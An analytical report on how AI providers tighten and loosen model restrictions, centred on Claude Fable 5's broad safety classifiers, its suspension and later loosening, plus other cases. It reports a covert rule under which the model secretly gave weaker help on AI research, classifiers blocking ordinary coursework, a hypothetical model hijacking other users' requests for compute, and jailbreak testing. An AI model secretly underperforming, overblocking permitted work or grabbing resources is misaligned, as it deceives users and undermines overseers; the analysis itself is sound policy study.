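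OpenAI's rule covers routers and gateways, services that pass a customer's requests to models from many companies. Since 20 November, these services have needed OpenAI's approval to offer direct access to its models, which they didn't need before. They must also meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. OpenAI gave a month's notice of the change. A provider that sees only the router's account can't easily tell whether one of the router's customers is asking for something dangerous, or whether a banned user has returned.

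Neither company published an estimate of the harm that preceded these changes, but Anthropic had described one example. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The disruption is probably small for honest customers of a router, who can usually open an account with OpenAI directly, but a legitimate business with Chinese owners cannot open one with Anthropic.

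### Does outside pressure make a restriction last?

A plausible reading of these cases is that tighter restrictions last when courts, regulators or app stores make it more expensive to stay permissive. In the two-period model, a provider tightens more readily when it bears more of the harm, and lawsuits and fines make it bear more.

| Restriction | How long access was open | Harm beforehand | Pressure | Outcome so far |
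|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika erotic roleplay, 2023 | Up to seven years | Unwanted advances, no age checks | Italian order | Restored for existing users only |
| Character.AI chat for minors, 2025 | About three years | Alleged deaths and self-harm | Lawsuits, regulators | Held |
| Grok edits of real people, 2026 | About three weeks for the edit button | About 3 million sexualised images (estimate) | Several governments | Kept, with leaks |
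| Claude game copying, 2026 | Not clear | Cloned games, extortion | No known order | Too early |
| Claude regions and owners, 2026 | Partly restricted since 2025 | Fraudulent accounts | No known order | Too early |
| OpenAI routers and gateways, 2026 | Not clear | Not published | No known order | Too early |

The best evidence for the pattern comes from the Grok case. X blocked Grok from generating certain images only in places where those images were illegal. The same company applied different rules to the same model in the same week, so the law is the obvious explanation for the difference.

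The other cases are harder to interpret because the restrictions with the most pressure behind them were also likely to meet the least resistance. Courts and regulators act quickly to protect children, and few adults will argue in public that a 14-year-old should have unlimited access to a romantic chatbot. Teenagers also spend less than adults. The lawsuits probably led Character.AI to impose its age limit, but once it had decided to do so, it might have kept the limit without them.

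Outside pressure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a restriction to last. Replika restored erotic roleplay for the users who had complained while the Italian authority was still investigating it. Anthropic kept its weekly usage caps, and Reddit kept its prices, without pressure from a regulator. Pressure may matter most when a restriction would cost the company money and its customers want it gone. OpenAI's second removal of GPT-4o might be an example, since lawsuits had accumulated by then, but the company had other reasons too.

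App stores can put more pressure on AI companies than most regulators can, because they can remove an app. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until the problem was fixed. Removal would have cut xAI off from new phone users, while tightening Grok's restrictions would lose it only the people who wanted that one feature. The apps stayed in both stores, so it is hard to tell whether the threat influenced xAI.

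Even when outside pressure works, it comes late. A family has to suffer a loss before it can sue, and a regulator usually needs evidence of harm before it can act. Replika had operated without age checks for years before Italy intervened. The response to Grok was faster because the evidence was public. If a model helped someone make a weapon in private, no such evidence would appear until it was too late, so a provider that waited for outside pressure might never get a useful warning.

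Some of the harm also moves to other apps. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about relationships with AI, found that complaints about new restrictions on Character.AI and Replika often led people to recommend alternatives, mainly ones with looser moderation. That may be a perfectly good outcome for an adult who wants erotic roleplay, but a vulnerable teenager could end up using the product of a smaller company with fewer safeguards and less to lose in court.

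### Stable Diffusion 2.0

A company can't remove an ability from open weights it has already released, but it can leave that ability out of the next version. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The first public version, released in August 2022, could produce nudity and imitate living artists. It came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone running the model could switch the filter off.

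For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data. The company discarded any picture that an automated classifier scored above 0.1, where 1 meant almost certainly unsafe. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, argued that an open model should not be able to depict both children and sexual content, because people would combine them. Removing images from the training data is more robust than adding a removable filter, since the model never learns much about what those images showed.

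The classifier had also thrown out many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew human bodies badly. The model was worse at copying named artists too, mainly because Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets the text. The Verge reported the reaction under the headline *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022). Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter discarded only the most obviously explicit images.

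Many users stayed with version 1.5, which was already on their computers. For them, the change caused almost no disruption, but it also had almost no effect on safety.

The older model continued to cause harm. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on data that included images of child sexual abuse, and recommended that websites stop distributing models based on it where they could (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but other people soon uploaded copies.

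### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, had more success with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026 and released as open weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

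People who moved from the old Kimi model to the new one lost nothing they were used to, and they got a model that was far better at hacking and more capable in general. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI had asked people to accept a model that was worse at things they cared about. Theories of loss aversion and reactance would both predict a backlash against Stable Diffusion 2.0 and almost none against Kimi.

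Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. Filtering reduced that rise by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Coding skill is useful for both attack and defence, so a model that learns to write and debug software well will pick up much of what it needs for hacking even without seeing examples of attacks. People with the right data and enough computing power could also train some of the missing knowledge back in.

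Earlier Kimi models remain available through the copies people have already downloaded. For hacking, this matters less than it did for Stable Diffusion, because the older model is less dangerous than the version that scored 90.5%. If Moonshot never published that version's weights, it applied its restriction before release, which is the only time an open developer can make a restriction last.

Suppose Moonshot discovers in 2027 that Kimi K3.1 Pro is being used in serious attacks. It could filter its next model more heavily, but attackers could keep using K3.1 Pro, which scores 81%. They would have a reason to upgrade only if the new model were better at hacking despite the filter.

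### Removing Chinese models from American companies

Companies that build products on open models can become dependent on them too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

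The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They therefore want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models, before dependence grows. The argument is the same as the one for a strict launch, except that the restriction would apply to customers and a government would impose it.

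Customisation is the strongest part of their case. Kim found that replacing a custom-trained model took far more new code than replacing one that developers had only prompted. Companies often choose open weights to train the model on their own data, so many would face the larger job. They would also have to repeat their testing, and a large company may not have a complete list of the products that contain a given model.

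An estimate of years may still be too pessimistic. The Pentagon's move off Claude went much faster than its users had predicted. Many companies already reach several models through one interface, which makes switching easier. Unlike the Pentagon, a company running downloaded weights can't have its model switched off by someone else, so it could replace the most sensitive uses first and leave the rest for later.

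Businesses would also point to the savings they would lose. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model because it was good, fast and cheap. A general ban would take away those savings even for low-risk uses, such as a chatbot that answers questions about bookings. The chairs' narrower proposal would preserve much of the savings. It would apply to contractors and infrastructure operators, where a compromised model could do the most damage, and many of them already have to keep records of the software they use.

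## Claude Fable 5: strict safeguards at launch, loosened later

Replika, Character.AI and xAI all restricted products that people had already been using freely. Anthropic instead launched Claude Fable 5 with limits it knew were too broad, planning to relax them later. It also had to add a restriction three weeks after launch.

### What Anthropic blocked on 9 June

Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous to sell openly. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few organisations that defend important software. It launched a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the hacking and biology skills of the restricted Mythos 5.

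Classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Flagged API requests failed unless the developer had set up a fallback.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains why the company no longer thought this was enough. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos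 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

### The safety margin

A classifier set to block only harmful requests will mistakenly let some through. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that it believes are probably harmless but that somewhat resemble harmful ones, and it calls this extra band a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and most harmful requests score above 70. Blocking everything above 50 would also catch a harmful request mistakenly scored at 55, along with all the harmless ones between 50 and 70.

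The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Anthropic argues that with a wide margin, a minor jailbreak will usually get the user an answer that was harmless anyway.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the safety margin much wider than at any earlier launch. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology does not need to distinguish homework from weapons research, so Anthropic could launch without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one. Programmers therefore got a better model in June, while biologists gained little from the launch but could still use Opus 4.8.

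### How many harmless requests it blocked

Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differed greatly between subjects. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent tester measured these differences by giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
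|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects, and with only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance. But the test leaves little doubt that the classifier blocked ordinary coursework. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and got an error message for each blocked question instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. One such error could stop an entire automated job.

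Anthropic was already adjusting the system. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, but it got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* appeared that week. Any measurement of the false-positive rate could go out of date within days.

### Trouble for outside evaluators

The safeguards also made it harder for independent organisations to test the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that customers received. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures.

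Vals AI also reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, whereas the independent tester found none in computer security. This is probably because the cybersecurity classifier reacts to practical tasks and ignores textbook questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that the safeguards intervened in about 35% of them. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

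ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation on the model because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have meant handing over its secret questions. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of the same rule, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

These difficulties limited what outsiders could learn from a strict launch. Anthropic could test the unrestricted model and invite selected outsiders to test it too, but most independent evaluators could not check Anthropic's conclusions.

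### The hidden limits on AI research

The loudest protest was about a rule that affected very few people. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that Fable 5 would, without telling the user, give deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI models, including designing specialised chips and the software that trains a model across many machines. Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model internally, and the weakened answer would still come from Fable 5.

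*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the rule would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within hours of the launch, AI researchers accused the company of sabotage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to have his access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". Some of the critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

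Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like flagged requests about biology. Anthropic explained to developers that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, and that it could launch one quickly with very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

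Hiding the restriction makes it harder to evade, because users who see a notice can reword a request until the notice disappears, but can't tell from a poor answer alone whether the model held back or made a mistake. Honest researchers can't tell either. They might spend days debugging code that the model had deliberately made worse, or publish measurements of a weakened model. Nobody could be sure they were outside the 0.03%, so even people whose work the rule never affected had reason to doubt Fable 5's answers.

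Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction entirely would have been much better. Honest users may have lost some access, because Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers. The quick apology fits the pattern in the pricing disputes, where companies made concessions to groups they needed. Anthropic needs researchers to believe its safety claims, and visible notices were a small concession.

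### The charge of self-interest

Critics also suspected that the rule protected Anthropic's business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would give one company power over the rest without slowing AI's progress. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for such research but let everyone else do so.

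Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It admitted in the system card that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave further reasons on 11 June: Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using its models to build competing ones, and the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

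Any of these reasons could be sincere, but a rule against helping competitors benefits Anthropic whether or not it makes anyone safer. Howard's objection is hard to answer if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace, but it is weaker if the danger is that careless developers will catch up.

The charge does not fit the biology block, which made Fable 5 less useful to paying customers and gave Anthropic no obvious commercial advantage. The block affected far more people than the rule on AI research but caused less outcry. Secrecy and a suspect motive evidently angered people more than the number of requests blocked.

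### Suspension and a stricter return

On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply with the US government's order. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company defended its safeguards in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by pointing out that many users had complained they were too broad.

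Anthropic later tested the method that Amazon's researchers had reported. Several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one attack demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the method had only unlocked routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a safety margin.

A wide safety margin has a political drawback because the more harmless behaviour a provider blocks, the more ways there are to get round the block without reaching anything dangerous, and a government may treat each of them as a failure. Customers still faced a 19-day suspension despite the strict launch. A looser launch might have fared no better, since researchers would probably have found more serious problems.

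Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that interrupted routine coding more often. This tightened restrictions on people who had already used the model, although most had used it for at most three days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some of them complained that the model had got worse since its first release, with coding more restricted and basic biology questions blocked.

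The complaint about coding matches what Anthropic had announced. The complaint about biology is harder to explain, because the launch classifier already blocked school biology questions and Anthropic had announced no change to it. Some users may not have asked such questions in June. If people came to treat the June version as normal within three days, they formed a reference point almost as fast as the students who were given mugs.

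Anthropic kept the stricter classifier despite the complaints. The suspension may have helped, because users were getting Fable 5 back after 19 days without it, even if it was slightly worse. They could also see that Anthropic had acted under government pressure. Some also complained about the plan to move the model out of subscriptions, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the safeguard.

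### Loosening from July to September

Users blocked by Fable 5 could first turn to another model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched before it changed Fable 5's biology classifier. Opus 5 did not divert questions about biology or chemistry, because Anthropic judged it less dangerous in those areas. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it also diverted fewer cybersecurity requests, cost less and did not require data retention. It scored one point higher than Fable 5 on a broad index of useful tasks. Anthropic then made Opus 5 the fallback for biology, so a blocked question got a better answer than it would have in June.

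On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. Its August announcement implied that the figure covers every biology fallback. If so, and if the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic later chose to allow about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the launch classifier diverted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, in which case biology fallbacks overall may have fallen by less.

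Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop came from a rule change that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in June. So within about two months of tightening the classifier, Anthropic openly allowed much of the behaviour that had preceded the suspension.

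The 60% cut is also relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, presumably the stricter July version. Anthropic did not say how much that version had increased interruptions. If it had multiplied them by 2.5, a 60% cut would only return them to the launch level. The increase was probably smaller, so Fable 5.1 probably interrupts coders less than Fable 5 did at launch.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule at the same time. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 without data retention until a new system let them store the records on infrastructure they controlled. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that model releases might routinely include updates that address customers' concerns.

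Anthropic made one term stricter. To hinder distillation, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Existing accounts can continue to do this until they move to a later model, which gives time to adapt both to honest developers and to anyone already using an account for distillation.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
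|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with almost all biology and many cybersecurity requests diverted | Strict from the start |
| 10 June | Limits on AI research made visible | Restriction kept |
| 12 June | Model suspended | All access lost |
| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | Tighter |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks cut by about 85% | Looser |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities | Looser |
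| 1 September | New API accounts lose an editing feature | Tighter for newcomers |

Professional biologists waited longest for looser safeguards. At launch, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join a trusted access programme within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, and it expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. The programme offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but at that point it was open only to a set of US organisations, so most working biologists still could not use Anthropic's best model with looser safeguards.

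### What users compared Fable 5 with

The changes in August and September gave users something they had not had on Fable 5, so they had little reason to protest. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called the less restricted Opus 5 a welcome update for most developers. This fits loss aversion, but nobody surveyed users before and after each change, and satisfied customers rarely write about a classifier that no longer interrupts them.

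The theory explains the reaction in June less well. It predicts weak reactance when a limit exists from the start, yet people complained about Fable 5's limits on its first day. Many had used Claude for years and saw the new model as the next version of a product they already had. Opus 4.8 had answered all 120 of the independent tester's questions, so a refusal from its more capable successor felt like a step back. Lambert described losing access to cutting-edge models, although he had never had an unrestricted Fable 5.

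A company can therefore launch a new model with strict safeguards and still face expectations created by its older models. The fallback reduced this problem because users whose requests were blocked got at least the kind of answer they had been getting before. Users of a company's first product would have no earlier version to compare it with, though they could still compare it with a competitor's product.

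Starting strict made the later change easier for customers. Loosening the biology classifier broke nobody's software and took nothing away. If the company had allowed biology requests in June and blocked them in August, research groups might have spent two months building on Fable 5 and then had to move their work elsewhere.

### The missing figure

Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the looser classifiers are as safe as the strict ones. The company has published how many fewer requests the looser ones divert, but not how many harmful requests each version let through. Before retiring the launch classifier for biology, Anthropic checked that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions, but that phrase doesn't specify how often.

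The published reduction cannot serve as a proxy for that rate, because harmful requests are presumably rare. Suppose 10,000 harmless biology requests and 10 harmful ones arrive in a week. The launch classifier diverts 9,000 of the harmless requests and all 10 harmful ones, while the new classifier diverts only 1,350 of the harmless requests. Total fallbacks drop by about 85% whether the new classifier catches all 10 harmful requests or misses five.

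Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These tests show that the safeguards are hard to defeat completely, but they do not measure how many ordinary harmful requests get through.

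Without that rate, we also cannot say how much harm the strict launch prevented. The benefit could have been large if a capable group wanted help with a weapon in June and July, or close to zero if nobody did.

### Whether other companies could do the same

Anthropic had advantages that many providers lack. Fable 5 was the strongest public model in several tests even when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, so programmers had a reason to put up with interruptions. Opus 4.8 was also good enough to be a tolerable fallback. A company whose best model is no better than its competitors' would give customers no such reason to accept extra refusals, and its fallback would be weaker too.

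Even Anthropic had limited room to restrict access once competitors caught up. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended the company's plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. From 20 July, the more expensive plans included Fable 5 for up to half of their usage limits. That was a commercial limit, and Anthropic kept the biology block for almost three more weeks. But a competitor that answered biology questions equally well would have put similar pressure on the safeguard.

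## Release practices that keep later tightening possible

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a crude biology block because an older model could answer the blocked questions and vetted partners could use a less restricted version. AI developers have been working out arrangements like these since 2019. Most of the evidence about them comes from proposals, policies and contracts, which show more about what companies intend than about how well the arrangements work.

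### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published only a much smaller version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Over the following months it published larger versions, in May and August, and let selected outside researchers study the larger models. It published the full model in November and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

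OpenAI could not recall any version it had published, but this staged release let it stop before publishing the next one. It had limited control over the timing, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should keep a model on their own servers and let people use it without getting a copy. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Publishing only part of the model therefore didn't separate good uses from bad ones. A developer that hosts its model can vet users,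 monitor what they do and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Shevlane was describing what a host is technically able to do. Replika's maker and OpenAI both had that ability, but both restored something they had just taken away from users.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, described six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Each step towards openness reduces the developer's control but makes the model easier for outsiders to examine.

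OpenAI has argued for releasing models early and often, which it calls iterative deployment, because some risks become apparent only when people use a system. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), the company wrote that it had prepared for political disinformation from GPT-3, but that the misuse it found included adverts for dubious medical products and racist role-play. This is what Fisher and Hanemann called dependent learning. But for most of the period before that post, people could use GPT-3 only after OpenAI had approved them, so its experience supports learning from real users but doesn't necessarily support releasing a model to everyone at once.

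### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues assume that testing before release will miss some dangers. A model can also become more dangerous after release, for instance when somebody finds a better way to connect it to other software, and even long, careful testing can't rule that out.

"Deployment Corrections" describes responses that range from blocking one account to destroying a model and its data. The options in between matter because a company that can only shut a model down completely will hesitate to act.

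O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into four stages, borrowed from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The company works out what could go wrong, what evidence would justify a restriction and who may order one. It also agrees on backup arrangements with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch how people use the model, keep testing it and separate real incidents from false alarms.
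3. **Execution.** The company alerts the authorities, restricts the model and moves critical customers to their backups.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It fixes and retests the model, ideally with outside help, and compensates customers where appropriate.

In one hypothetical case, a model starts answering 15% of requests with unrelated text. One copy of it has hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team uses authority agreed in advance to shut the model down.

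A real company might not act so readily. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the company could damage its reputation by breaking customers' products, lose revenue during the outage and face legal claims if its contracts don't allow the restriction. Less cautious competitors could take its customers, and an open model might soon offer the same dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that companies under competitive pressure will play down risks before launch and rely on fixing problems later.

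Providers have since adopted many of the milder measures, including classifiers, fallbacks and access for vetted users. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 shows what can happen without enough preparation. An order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended a list of approved customers who could keep access when everyone else lost it.

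### Widening access gradually

If a provider admits users in stages, fewer people will depend on the model when the provider discovers a problem. Suppose one user in 50,000 would reveal a certain danger, and the provider admits 1,000 people, then 100,000, then 10 million. The first group has a 2% chance of revealing the danger and the second has an 86% chance, so the provider would probably have to restrict access for 100,000 people instead of 10 million.

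Using a trial to predict how people will use a model assumes that early users behave like later ones. The organisations that had access to Claude Mythos Preview before Fable 5's public launch are good at finding technical flaws, but their use is unlikely to show how a lonely teenager or a criminal would use a model. A provider that wants to learn about ordinary use needs to include some ordinary users in its trial.

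Trusted access reduces the disruption from a restriction by exempting the people who would lose most. GPT-3's approval process was an early example. Shevlane also mentions a Google service, open only to some customers, that recognises only certain celebrities' faces. The provider has to build the checks before it needs them, and small organisations may struggle to qualify. Anthropic's programme for life scientists had barely started three months after Fable 5's launch.

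Attackers can also target approved accounts. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to break through a second company's filters. The second company considers keeping its approved customers online but decides that the attackers could hack those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone's access.

### Fallbacks, fixed versions and notice

A fallback model lets users keep part of what they had, as Fable 5's did, but it must not share the problem that led to the restriction. In the hijacked requests case, the company refuses to bring back an older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues add that customers may need to fall back on ordinary software or human staff, and that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the use of AI from the start could be safer.

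Many providers give API customers dated versions of a model that stay the same until they are retired. A developer can test the next version before moving to it, so fewer products break unexpectedly. But a dated version also keeps any flaws it was released with. The provider can still change the classifiers around it, so it may stop answering some questions it used to answer.

Anthropic has promised in its API documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI's notice has varied more, from a year for the Assistants API to two weeks for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users had no software to rewrite when GPT-4o was retired, but some were more attached to the model than developers were.

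In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it has about future models. One reason it gave was that some users value particular models and lose something when those models are retired.

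Keeping a retired model's weights makes the retirement easier to undo if the replacement turns out badly, though it doesn't give anyone continued access. This could make a company more willing to withdraw a model it has doubts about, but it could also encourage users to hold out for the model's return, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

Longer notice makes migration easier but postpones the restriction. If a restriction would prevent ten serious misuses a month, 60 days' notice allows about 20 of them and six months' notice allows 60. A provider can promise long notice for ordinary retirements and reserve the right to act immediately in an emergency, but customers then have to trust it not to call a commercial decision an emergency.

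### Contract terms and triggers

A provider can reserve the right to tighten restrictions in its contracts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling customers before launch that restrictions may follow, and deciding in advance who would receive refunds or credits. Otherwise, a company might delay a restriction during an incident because it doesn't know what the refunds will cost. OpenAI's consumer terms let it suspend people whose use could harm others. The terms also promise notice and a refund of unused payments if OpenAI discontinues a service.

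Such terms should reduce legal disputes, and customers who have read them will be less surprised by a restriction. But the terms won't fix a product that the restriction breaks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can settle who is liable without preventing the harm. A very broad clause may also make a provider too quick to tighten, since customers would bear most of the disruption. Unity's customers objected strongly in part because the company had removed a clause that protected them from new terms.

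Companies can also decide in advance what would trigger a restriction. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of proof that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would call an emergency meeting and move most users to an older model until it had fixed the problem. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to argue, once revenue is at stake, that the evidence isn't strong enough.

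Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to what a model can do. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Applying such a trigger to a model that millions of people already use would be harder than applying it to a new one.

Triggers can go off too easily, and a company that writes its own can change them. Triggers also cover only dangers that someone has foreseen, so O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed. They cite Toyota's system, which lets any worker on a production line stop the line.

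### Plans for switching models

Customers can reduce their losses by preparing to use another model. O'Brien and colleagues would require those in critical industries to keep a backup. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed a comparable duty on some financial firms since January 2025, requiring them to have exit plans for technology services that support their most important functions. A plan is useful only if the firm tests it, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

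When customers can switch easily, a restriction hurts them less, so the provider has less reason to avoid imposing it. But the provider is also more likely to lose them, and if they move a blocked task to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the restriction may prevent no harm. Switching plans are therefore most useful when other providers apply similar rules or when the problem is specific to one model.

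### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, which delayed some launches. He wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring, and it planned to try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to develop later ones.

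Anthropic had avoided this kind of delay in June by launching Fable 5 with an overly broad classifier. That launch kept some users from getting the model's full benefits, while a pause keeps potential users from getting any. But a pause lets Anthropic change a model's safeguards without disrupting customers, because nobody has built anything on an unreleased model.

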